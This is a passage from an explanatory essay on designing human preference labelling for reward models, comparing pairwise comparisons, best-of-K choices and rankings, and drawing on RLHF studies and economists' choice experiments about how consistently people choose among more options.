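The true threshold is lower, because the three comparisons all involve the same winner. If the labeller overrates that option, several of them can be wrong at once. Under the softmax rule, if a labeller picks an option with probability p, her choice provides β²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about that option's value. Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown number. With four equal options, p is ¼ and the information is 3/16 of β². A comparison of two equal options provides ¼ of β² about each of them, but a given option appears in only half of the pairs drawn from the four, so the average is ⅛. The four-way choice is therefore worth 3/16 ÷ 1/8 = 1.5 comparisons instead of three. With 1.5 in the inequality, four options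 are better only while the flip rate is below about 26%, so even a small increase in error removes their advantage.

A choice among K nearly equal options is worth 2(K − 1)/K comparisons, which is always less than two. A ranking is worth more because it is a series of choices. To rank four options, the labeller picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. Together, these choices are worth 1.5 + 1.33 + 1, or about 3.8 comparisons.

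| Question | Most bits | Comparisons implied | Worth in separate comparisons | Reading time | Worth per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 s | 1.0 |
| Best of four | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 140 s | 1.1 |
| Best of seven | 2.8 | 6 | 1.7 | 200 s | 0.9 |
| Rank four | 4.6 | 6 | 3.8 | 140 s | 2.7 |
| Rank seven | 12.3 | 21 | 8.8 | 200 s | 4.4 |

The last two columns count only reading time, and the table assumes that people are equally consistent in every format. Under these assumptions, picking the best of seven yields information more slowly than comparing pairs, and three is narrowly the best number of options when people pick only one. Ranking four has a much larger advantage, since sorting could take an extra four minutes before comparing pairs became equally efficient.

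For OpenAI's 2019 tasks, the same calculation gives about 22% more information per token read with four Reddit summaries than with two, and about 5% more with four continuations of a book passage than with two. These gains are modest, given that having four options makes the question harder.

Four-way choices look better when one option stands out. If it leads each of the other three by 3, with β = 1, a four-way choice provides about five times as much information about the size of that lead as a comparison of a random pair from the set, but only a third as much about the order of any two of the others. A developer who mainly wants to recognise excellent answers might reasonably accept that trade-off.

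The reading times above are invented, but Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured response times for a much shorter task. People judged whether words were positive or negative. They either labelled a single word, picked the most positive or most negative word from a list and labelled it, or ranked the list and marked where the positive words ended. Simulated annotators then answered questions of each kind until a classifier reached 75% accuracy:

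| Question | Time per answer | Most bits per minute | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 14 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four and label | 6.5 s | 28 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 s | 24 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed the fewest answers but took slightly longer overall than choosing. Each extra word added 0.6 seconds to a choice and 4.4 seconds to a ranking. People spend almost all of the time sorting when the options are single words, but much more of it reading when the options are long answers. Both tasks require that reading, so ranking should compare better with long answers. Word lists can't settle this, however, because sorting four essays is also harder than sorting four words.

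### Full rankings or pairs?

A developer who has collected rankings can fit a reward model to them in two ways. One uses the probability of the whole ranking. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the softmax rule to rankings, this is the product of the probabilities of the successive choices:

P(ranking) = Πₖ exp(βv₍ₖ₎) / Σⱼ≥ₖ exp(βv₍ⱼ₎),

where v₍ₖ₎ is the value of the option in place k. The other method splits the ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and applies the ordinary two-way loss to each.

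*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting the full ranking likelihood and splitting each ranking into pairs both converge on the true reward, if that reward is a weighted sum of known features and people follow the Plackett–Luce model. With n rankings, both error bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The full likelihood has lower variance in large samples because splitting treats overlapping pairs as independent evidence.

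Splitting a ranking of ordinary length into pairs loses little information compared with using the full likelihood. When the options are nearly equal in value, a ranking of K options split into pairs is worth 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) separate comparisons. For four options this is 3.6, compared with 3.8 for the full likelihood, a loss of 6%. For seven options it is 7.9, compared with 8.8, a loss of 11%. A developer could accept these losses if pairs had any practical advantage.

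OpenAI used the splitting method for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, to speed up collection, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave six to 36 pairs. OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item. The stated reason is computational efficiency. With nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs, so processing the pairs one by one would mean running the reward model 72 times. Keeping the pairs together reduces this to nine.

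Keeping each prompt's pairs together should also reduce overfitting. If the developer shuffled the pairs into the dataset, the reward model would train on the same response up to eight times in a single pass and could start to memorise it. Counting pairs also overstates the amount of data. OpenAI's 33,000 training prompts would give about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, but by the formula above these are equivalent to only about 120,000 to 360,000 separate comparisons.

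### What happened when researchers varied the set size

In simulations, bigger sets and fuller answers usually help. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) used simulated users to teach a reward to a simulated car and a simulated lunar lander over 25 questions. Each user either picked the best of three or five options or ranked all of them. Ranking worked better than picking at both sizes, and ranking three did as well as picking from five. That match is about what one would expect, since the upper limits on information are similar, at 2.6 bits for ranking three and 2.3 for picking from five. With the illustrative reading times, ranking three would also save 40 seconds of reading. However, the simulated users needed no effort to rank the options.

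In *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring*, Huang and Perez (2018) used a simulation to compare set sizes for scoring bank customers' risk of money laundering. An expert would mark the most risky and the least risky customer profile in each set. Errors in the estimated scores were largest with sets of two and similar across sets of three or more, with the lowest at four and five. Huang and Perez chose sets of four for the real system.

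The question format explains much of this. In a set of two, marking the least risky customer adds nothing once the expert has marked the most risky. In a set of four, the two marks determine the order of five of the six pairs. Each profile appeared once per questionnaire, so the same 188 profiles gave 94 comparisons in sets of two and 235 in sets of four. This is a fair argument for asking people to mark both the best and the worst option. It doesn't show that experts would answer four-way questions as accurately as two-way ones, because the simulated expert apparently made no mistakes.

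*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) also reports that a model needs fewer questions to learn preferences when people rank more options in each one. But this count doesn't include the extra time each question takes.

A more recent test used an AI judge that makes real errors. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, to compare pictures of a simulated robot arm by how far it had got with a task. The judge either compared two pictures or ranked three, four or five. In every condition it answered four questions per round of training. These are the average success rates of the trained robots over five runs:

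| Source of the reward | How the reward model was fitted | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Two-way loss | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of three | Full likelihood | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of three | Split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of four | Full likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four | Split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
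| Rankings of five | Full likelihood | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five | Split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| True reward | Not applicable | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No ranking size or fitting method performed best on all three tasks. The fitting methods differed significantly only for rankings of five on the button task (26% against 7%, p = 0.045), and that difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.405). Katkuri and colleagues still treat it as a sign that the full likelihood may help with longer rankings, which seems too hopeful given standard errors of up to 22 percentage points.

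More strikingly, rankings of five didn't clearly beat pairs, even though they imply ten times as many comparisons per question. The results with the true reward show that two of the tasks left plenty of room for improvement. Perhaps the judge ranked the pictures poorly, or made the same mistakes in every format, in which case more comparisons would not help. The number of questions did seem to matter on the drawer task. When the judge ranked only one set of three per round, average success was 49% with the full likelihood and 55% with splitting, and some runs failed completely.

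### How near-duplicates reverse a preference

The softmax rule assumes that an extra option leaves the odds between the other options unchanged, an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using guesses about somebody's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each win 50% of the time. When "feline" is added as a third option, the rule predicts that each option wins a third of the time. But dog lovers have no reason to change their answer, so "dog" should still win 50%, while "cat" and "feline" split the rest.

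This can reverse the learned order. Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones. When labellers choose between one of each, the detailed answer wins 60% of the time, and with β = 1 the reward model learns a gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41 in its favour. If the set contains two detailed answers and one short one, the detailed answers split the 60% evenly, so each wins 30% of the time and the short one wins 40%. The reward model then favours the short answer by ln(40/30) = 0.29, although most people like it less. This happens even if no labeller makes a mistake, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong result more certain.

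When labellers choose among three detailed answers and one short one, they must pick a detailed answer more than 75% of the time for the reward model to score that kind higher. Xu and colleagues tested a case just below that threshold. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated labellers who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. They then trained a reward model on 800 questions. When each question had one answer of each kind, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices in new two-way questions. When each had one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the short answers higher.

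This failure is expected if the three informative answers share 70% of the choices equally, because each then wins only 23%, less than the short answer's 30%. At 80% support, each would win about 27% against the short answer's 20%, so the reward model should have got the order right. Xu and colleagues used a single prompt and fixed the mix of answers, so their experiment shows that the failure can happen in a real reward model, but not how often it does.

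They also derived when it happens if the options are random samples from a language model. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, each person cares only about the kind, and a share s of the model's answers is of the first kind. In sets of K, the first kind gets the higher reward only if the share of people who prefer it exceeds

(s − sᴷ) / (1 − sᴷ − (1 − s)ᴷ).

For s = 80%, this threshold is 50% with pairs, 66% with sets of four and 75% with sets of seven. Training tends to make the preferred kind of answer more common, which raises s and therefore the threshold. Once a system has begun to improve, its choice sets could train the reward model to undo the improvement. The 2019 project faced this risk because it applied the softmax loss to four outputs from one model, but there is no evidence on how much it mattered.

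The softmax rule can be defended for the kind of mistake it was built to describe, in which a labeller perceives each option with its own independent error. Two copies of an answer then give it two chances to look better than it is. The rule fails when labels vary because of lasting differences between people, or because of an error that affects both copies equally, such as a weakness for a confident tone. Real labels contain all three kinds of variation, so the rule is probably somewhat wrong for most sets with similar options.

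Asking for a ranking largely solves the problem in the example with two detailed answers. People who like detail rank both detailed answers above the short one. If the developer splits the rankings into pairs, each detailed answer beats the short one 60% of the time, which is correct. The full likelihood also gets the order right, but overstates the preference at 67%. Splitting is therefore safer here, and that may matter more than the few per cent of information it loses. Splitting a simple best-of-three choice into pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the short answer still beats each detailed answer more often than it loses to it.

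Asking people to compare two answers at a time reduces the effect of near-duplicates but does not remove it. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a near-copy of an answer to a dataset of pairs can noticeably change the learned rewards when people have different tastes. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate, which depends on the answers they are compared with. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. If every pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 57.5%, so A ranks first. With a copy of C added, A still wins 60% but B wins 63%, so B ranks first.

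Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies split one weight between them. In a case study, simulated labellers compared descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. With the standard method, adding near-copies moved the highest reward from romance to art, while the weighted method gave nearly the same rewards with and without them. They chose this example to illustrate the problem and caution that it doesn't show how common near-copies are. The method also needs a measure of similarity that matches what people care about. Otherwise, two answers that differ only in one wrong date might count as near-copies.

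### Options nobody read

If a labeller reads only two of four options and picks the better one, the softmax loss treats her as having rejected three options when she rejected one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of mismatch. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

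Assuming that a person considered more options than they did causes more harm if they missed the best one. Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava, and robots that inferred a reward from those routes. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost by being wrong about which routes the person had considered. When the robot assumed too many routes, average regret was about zero (−0.04) if the person had considered the best route and 0.23 if they had not. Results varied widely within each group of 24 cases, and the typical case had no regret, so the averages reflect a minority of serious failures.

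The same distinction applies to labelling. The two extra rejections are correct and harmless if the labeller would have picked the same answer after reading all four, but if she skipped the best answer, the label counts against it.

Suppose a labeller reads only two of the four options, chosen at random, and always picks the better of the two. She picks the best option 50% of the time, the second best 33%, the third 17% and the worst never. Her label implies that her pick beats each of the other three options, and on average 22% of those comparisons are wrong, even though the one she made was correct. Because the skipping is random, the options are still ranked correctly with enough labels. If a labeller always stops after the first two options, shuffling them makes the skipping random. Shuffling doesn't help if she skips the longest answers, because the reward model would then learn to give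 long answers lower scores, including good ones she never read.

A developer could record which answers a labeller opened and include only those in the loss. If the record is uncertain, it seems safer to include too many answers than too few. In the grid experiments, average regret was by far the highest, at 2.06, when the person had not considered the best route and the robot's list also left out some routes the person had considered. The robot could then infer the opposite of what the person wanted. For this reason, Freedman and colleagues recommend erring towards a large assumed set. Their evidence comes from demonstrations in small simulated worlds, so the exact figures can't be assumed to apply to people comparing text.

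### Choosing questions people can answer

A developer can also get more information from each minute of labelling by choosing better questions. Many methods pick the question whose answer the reward model is least able to predict, but people can find these questions hard too. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to move its arm, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. If the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a correct answer would rule out half of the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

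Bıyık and colleagues prove that the ideal question under volume removal, a popular selection method, consists of identical options, because those leave the answer as uncertain as possible. Despite this flaw, the method works in practice, but only because the search usually stops at another question first.

They propose choosing the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known.

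The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is large when even a person with settled preferences would be unsure. For two identical options, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Suppose instead that half of the plausible rewards imply that the person would pick A 95% of the time, and the other half imply that she would pick B 95% of the time. The robot is as uncertain as before, but the person is much less so, and the gain is 0.71 bits. At 55% instead of 95%, the gain would be 0.007 bits, so it would take about 100 such questions to match one at 95%.

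The rule favours questions that are easy in the sense that each person could answer confidently, though different people would choose different options. If the robot can already predict which option the person will choose, the first term is close to zero and the robot learns almost nothing from the answer. The rule also fits the earlier finding that reward models trained only on comparisons between two middling answers often failed to improve the choice of answers.

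In simulations, this rule learned rewards faster than volume removal. People who tried both methods, in simulation and with a real robot arm, found this rule's questions easier. Bıyık and colleagues also allow an "about equal" answer, so people don't have to guess. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) has the same goal but instead changes the model of how people respond, which a developer can combine with any method of selecting questions.

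These rules depend on an accurate model of the labeller. The softmax rule treats a question as hard only when the options are close in value. But a labeller may answer quickly and confidently because one response sounds more assertive, and the rule would count that question as easy and informative. It also has no term for a labeller who lacks the knowledge to judge, unless somebody adds one.

The information-gain rule also favours larger sets unless the developer penalises them. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that the expected information always rose with the number of options, which is inevitable if people answer just as consistently when they have more options. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when even the best question's penalty exceeds its gain. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues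 divide the information by the expected time. In their simulations, choosing the type of question this way cut annotation time by more than 57% compared with labelling single words.

Dividing bits by labelling time means the developer doesn't have to decide how many bits a minute of labelling is worth, but it provides no stopping point. Both methods need a realistic error rate for each set size. In the example, raising the error rate for four-way choices from 25% to 27% would make them worse than pairs.

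## Do people choose less consistently when they see more options?

Economists have tested this by varying the number of options in surveys, with conflicting results. In one survey people did best with about five options, other surveys found little effect, and in a recent experiment adding just a third option distorted the answers. Difficult trade-offs between options may do more harm than a longer list. But the options in these surveys were short descriptions of things like yogurts and journeys, so the results are only a rough guide to how labellers cope with several long answers.

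### How a choice experiment separates values from consistency

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly among products described by a few features. In *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001) asked 909 Dutch yogurt eaters to imagine buying dessert in a self-service restaurant. Each yogurt had a price, a fruit content, a fat content and up to four other features, and people could also choose none. Because the researchers set the features, they knew exactly how the options differed, which is rarely true of two answers from a language model.

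The analysis treats the value of a yogurt as the sum of the values of its features. Choices follow the softmax rule, except that each question s has its own consistency factor:

P(i) = exp(βₛvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βₛvⱼ).

Choices reveal only the product of β and v, so the researchers set β to 1 for one question and assume that a person values each feature the same way in every question. They can then estimate β for the other questions relative to that one. If people respond half as strongly to every feature, β has halved. A lower β cannot explain why people would respond less to price but as strongly as before to fruit, because the relative weights have changed.

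Economists often check this with willingness to pay, which is the value of a feature divided by the value of a unit of money. Conlon and colleagues estimated that recyclable packaging added 0.568 to a yogurt's value and each extra guilder on the price subtracted 0.974, so the average person would pay about 0.58 guilders for the packaging. If β halves, both numbers appear to halve and the ratio stays at 0.58.

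The same distinction matters for a reward model, where the ratio might be the weight of accuracy relative to length. If a bigger choice set only lowers β, the developer can compensate by collecting more labels, roughly in proportion to 1/β². If it changes the relative weights, the error is systematic and the reward model learns a different reward.

### From two options to seven

Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, varied five aspects of a survey about travel times and costs: the number of options, the number of features, the number of levels per feature, the range of those levels, and the number of questions. All five affected consistency, but none had a systematic effect on willingness to pay. One would expect this if the design mainly changed the amount of random error.

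Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, varied only the number of options and questions, and found that five options and six questions worked best. Willingness to pay also changed, so the number of options may have affected what people seemed to want as well as how consistently they chose. Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, repeated the approach of the travel survey in the UK. Complexity mattered less than they expected, and people answered some of the more complex versions more consistently.

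In Conlon and colleagues' yogurt experiment, everyone first answered eight questions with two yogurts and the option of choosing neither. The researchers then randomly assigned people to six groups, each of which answered another eight questions of a different kind. The last column shows the average estimate of β over those eight questions.

| Second set of questions | Options, counting "none" | People | Average β |
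|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first set | 3 | 147 | 1.08 |
| One extra yogurt | 4 | 164 | 1.58 |
| Two extra yogurts | 5 | 163 | 1.58 |
| Four extra yogurts | 7 | 137 | 1.45 |
| Three features instead of seven | 3 | 153 | 1.53 |
| Larger differences between yogurts | 3 | 145 | 0.85 |

People apparently chose more consistently when they had more yogurts to choose from, though slightly less consistently with seven options than with five. Practice is unlikely to explain the increase, because the group whose questions stayed the same had an average β of 1.08, the same as everyone's average in the first set.

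Part of the increase with four options may come from how the researchers built those questions. The extra yogurt was identical to one of the others except for one feature, on which it was worse. Anyone who notices this will never pick the worse yogurt, but the softmax rule predicts that people will choose it almost as often as the slightly better one. Fitting the rule to such choices therefore raises the estimate of β. This doesn't explain the results for five and seven options, because the researchers replaced any yogurt in those questions that was worse than another in every respect that differed.

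Conlon and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the size of the task had no significant effect on accuracy. One of their measures is the probability of choosing the best option, corrected for chance in the same way as an agreement rate. Their estimates imply that going from three options to seven lowers this probability by about 4 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point fall to a 6-point rise. Their measure of task size also combines the number of options with the number of features. In the table, consistency is higher with more options and lower with more features, so these effects would partly cancel in a combined measure.

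*From simple to complex* (Vossler and Zawojska, 2025) provides the best evidence against larger sets. In this online experiment, participants made choices about publicly provided goods with real money at stake. A single question with two options and a series of such questions gave the same estimates of willingness to pay, but a series of questions with three options gave lower estimates of demand. With three options, people more often chose the status quo in every question, and the value they placed on one good depended on which other good was in the set. Vossler and Zawojska conclude that these effects outweigh the statistical advantage of asking about three options.

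This is a change in apparent values, so it is more serious than a loss of consistency. It may not apply fully to labellers, because a labeller choosing between summaries has no status quo to fall back on. People choosing public goods may also have strategic reasons not to pick their favourite. According to *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment*, a textbook section on survey design, economists generally think that two-way questions give people a reason to answer truthfully, but whether this holds for a series of questions with more options is still open. The finding that one good's value depended on the other good offered with it is more relevant to labelling, because training a reward model with the softmax rule relies on this not happening.

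### Difficult trade-offs

In the yogurt experiment, the group that chose least consistently saw only two yogurts at a time, but the researchers had increased the differences between them. The price gap rose from 0.40 to 0.80 guilders, and the fattier yogurt had 7.5% fat instead of 3.5%. Bigger differences can make a choice harder, because if one yogurt is much cheaper and the other much healthier, the person has to give up a lot either way.

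Conlon and colleagues found the same pattern across all the questions. Accuracy fell when a yogurt combined very good features with very bad ones, and rose when the same features favoured both yogurts. It also rose with the overall difference in value between the yogurts, but the choice rule predicts this even if β stays the same.

Other surveys support the idea that large differences make choices less consistent. According to the textbook section, Caussade and colleagues and a later environmental survey, *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, both found that people chose more consistently when feature levels covered a narrow range.

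However, some of this apparent inconsistency may come from how the models measure value. The yogurt model seems to treat 7% more fat as exactly seven times as bad as 1% more. If people care less about each additional per cent, the model overestimates the value gap between very different yogurts. People then respond to the gap less than the model predicts, which lowers the estimate of β.

Work by the economists Joffre Swait and Wiktor Adamowicz shows how much the measure of difficulty matters. They calculated the complexity of a question as its entropy,

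H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of choosing option i. Entropy is 0 when one option is certain to win and 1.39 when four options are equally attractive. It therefore rises with both the number of options and their closeness in value.

Swait and Adamowicz (1996), in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, pooled six surveys on products ranging from campsites to consumer loans. People chose most consistently when entropy was about 1.0, equivalent to between two and three equally attractive options. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, found that complexity affected consistency in eight of ten datasets, but the pattern was reversed, with consistency lowest at intermediate complexity and higher for both the simplest and the most complex questions.

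The two papers calculated the probabilities differently. The earlier one gave every feature equal weight, while the later one used the values the model estimated from people's choices. Some of the later paper's results are also hard to believe. For a survey on orange juice, the fitted formula implies that people were about eight times as consistent when all four juices were equally attractive as when they were least consistent. It seems more likely that people noticed small differences and responded less than proportionally to large ones, as may have happened with the yogurts.

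Neither paper isolates the effect of the number of options, because every survey in them used choice sets of a fixed size. They give stronger evidence that β varies with the question than that any particular level of complexity is best. Environmental economists have also studied how complexity affects consistency, for example in DeShazo and Fermo's *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (2002).

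### Why the results conflict

One reason may be that people work harder when the task looks bigger. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people can see at a glance how many yogurts there are and adjust their effort, but can't tell in advance how hard the trade-offs will be. This would explain why trade-offs lowered accuracy and extra options did not. The experiment didn't measure effort, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the effect of extra options should depend on how much people care about the result. Swait and Adamowicz's 1999 model similarly assumes that people have limited effort and put more of it into decisions where a good choice brings a larger gain. A labeller who earns the same for every answer has little reason to put more effort into a longer question.

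With more options, a person is also more likely to find one that suits them well. In *Effects of the number of alternatives in public good discrete choice experiments*, Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2021) call this matching, and contrast it with the added complexity of comparing more options. In a survey with a "none" option, someone who finds a very good match has an easy decision. In *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments*, Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues found that people kept the status quo less often when they had more alternatives, and took this as a sign of matching. In an earlier study, Kevin Boyle and Semra Özdemir found that people kept the status quo more often when the number of options rose from two to three.

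The decline in status quo choices is only weak evidence of matching, because under the softmax rule, adding options reduces the share of every existing one. Matching may also help labellers less than shoppers. A labeller who must pick the best of four summaries has no "none" option, so accuracy depends on the gap between the best summary and the runner-up. That gap tends to shrink as the set grows. If output quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between the top two is 1.13 in sets of two, 0.73 in sets of four and 0.59 in sets of seven. Labellers will therefore miss the best option more often in larger sets even if β stays the same, which can look like a loss of consistency.

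Choice overload is the idea that too many options make people choose badly or avoid choosing. Swait and Adamowicz cite experiments by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which some people put off a decision, looked for more alternatives or fell back on a default when the choice became more complex. Labellers usually have to answer, so overload would more likely lead them to guess or take a shortcut. The textbook section describes some evidence of such shortcuts from a 2017 survey, in which people who saw four or five alternatives besides the status quo seemed more likely to treat a high price as a sign of quality. A labeller with four long answers might use length in the same way, which would bias the labels instead of just adding noise. The evidence is mixed, since another survey in the section found the same willingness to pay with two options as with three.

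Differences in taste between people can look like inconsistency. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If everyone shared the same values, the softmax rule would predict about 88% for the last pair. A researcher who assumed shared values might conclude that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit, when they may just have different tastes.

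But the same figures could come from people who never make a mistake:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Si developed a test for whether differences in taste could explain such patterns and applied it to two existing experiments, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images. In both, differences between people explained the data well, with no need to assume that some pairs were harder to compare than others.

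Si's experiments used only pairs, but the problem also affects comparisons between choice sets of different sizes. In the earlier example, adding a second detailed answer split the vote and put the less popular short answer ahead. A researcher who assumed everyone had the same tastes would think the third option had confused people, although nobody made a mistake. Conlon and colleagues' model is less vulnerable to this problem because it lets people value the features differently, whereas Swait and Adamowicz's models use one set of values for everyone in a survey.

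A randomised study of health decisions shows how much this can change the result. de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues (2019), in *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, surveyed about 2,500 Dutch adults on flu vaccination or bowel cancer screening. Each person answered 16 questions, with two options, three options, or eight questions of each kind. Halfway through, another question described the real vaccination or screening programme and asked whether they would take part. The researchers then used the 16 answers to predict this one:

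| Correct predictions | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination, same values for everyone | 56.8% | 51.5% |
| Vaccination, allowing for personal differences | 81.6% | 93.6% |
| Screening, same values for everyone | 80.6% | 79.9% |
| Screening, allowing for personal differences | 91.2% | 97.1% |

Two options seemed better when the model assumed everyone had the same values, and three seemed clearly better when it allowed values to differ between people. People coped about equally well with both formats. About 3% of each group found the vaccination questionnaire difficult, compared with about 9% for the screening questionnaire, where slightly more people dropped out with three options (16% against 12%).

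The advantage of three options may come mostly from the chance to refuse rather than from the number of options. Every three-way question let people refuse the vaccination or screening, but some two-way questions made them choose between two versions of it. The three-way answers therefore contained more information about who tends to refuse, which the researchers were trying to predict. For screening, 93% of people said they would take part, so assuming that everyone would accept is more accurate than the best predictions from the two-way questions.

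### One response at a time, or two?

Developers usually prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect comparisons to produce more reliable labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this with 33 postgraduate computer science students and 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

The students rated each response from 1 to 5. At another time, they saw the same responses in pairs and either chose the better one or marked no preference. Two students judged every pair. To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev counted the response with the higher rating as preferred:

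| What is compared | Same verdict | Opposite preferences | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people's ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people's comparisons | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person's ratings and comparisons | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, only one of the two verdicts expressed a preference. The corrected figures give partial credit for these near misses.

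These results are not good evidence that comparisons produce more reliable labels. The students agreed with each other slightly more often when comparing responses, but they also chose opposite responses more often. Ratings on a five-point scale hide some disagreement, because someone who gives both responses a 4 has expressed no preference between them.

More surprisingly, each student's ratings matched their own comparisons only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different people's comparisons matched each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats measure different things. That may be partly true, especially since they deliberately left "quality" undefined, and a student could have focused on safety in one format and usefulness in the other. But no student repeated a format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. In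 the earlier repeat test with people's own ChatGPT queries, participants who used the same format twice gave the same verdict only 68% of the time. The two studies used different people and responses, but the similar figures suggest that the format may explain only a small part of the mismatch.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that when the students disagreed about a pair in one format, they rarely disagreed about it in the other. The correlation between the two sets of disagreements was about 0.2, which they took as evidence that few pairs are ambiguous in every format. But with only two people judging each pair, chance has a large effect on which pairs show a disagreement, so the correlation would be low even if the same pairs were hard in both formats. Combining ratings with comparisons did not increase overall agreement.

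When people rank all the options, their second and third choices may not reflect the same preferences as their first. *Two for the price of one* (2022) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to rank the options, to pick the best and the worst, or to pick the best and then the next best. First and second choices reflected different preferences, and the preferences people expressed also varied between methods by more than differences in consistency could explain. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that people apply the same values at every step of a ranking. If they don't, training on the extra comparisons from a ranking may make the reward model less accurate about what people would choose first.

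### From short lists to long answers

None of these experiments gave people the same model outputs both in pairs and in sets of four. OpenAI's move from four options to two comes closest, but too many other things changed at once to isolate the effect. For now, any estimate of the effect on labellers has to rely on studies of how people choose between yogurts, journeys and vaccinations.

The surveys probably underestimate how inconsistently people choose among long answers. In the surveys that Swait and Adamowicz analysed in 1999, the options stood side by side in a table, so participants could compare prices by reading along one row. A labeller with four answers has to find the relevant claim in each one and remember it while reading the others. Each extra 500-word answer also takes several minutes to read and check, whereas an extra yogurt adds only a few short entries to the table, so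 a labeller saves much more time by skipping an option than a survey participant does.

Survey participants also answer far fewer questions than labellers do over weeks of work. Chung and colleagues found that six questions worked best, and the textbook section cites a survey that asked 26 with no clear signs of fatigue. However, labellers get more practice and can receive feedback on their work.

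The findings on trade-offs should carry over better, because labellers face trade-offs too. In the earlier example, one summary misses the main point and another invents a detail. Showing two such summaries instead of four shortens the question but does not make it easier to decide which fault is worse.

A developer can work out how far consistency, measured by β, can fall before a larger set loses its advantage. With the reading times used earlier, a fall of just over 3% would cancel the advantage of picking the best of four over comparing two. For OpenAI's Reddit summaries, the limit is about 9%. With ranking four, β could fall by almost 40% before comparing pairs became equally efficient for the same reading time. In the yogurt experiment, average β fell by about 8% between five options and seven, but rose by nearly half between three and five. Neither figure is precise enough to show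 whether picking the best of four would keep its advantage, since a fall of a few per cent could cancel it.

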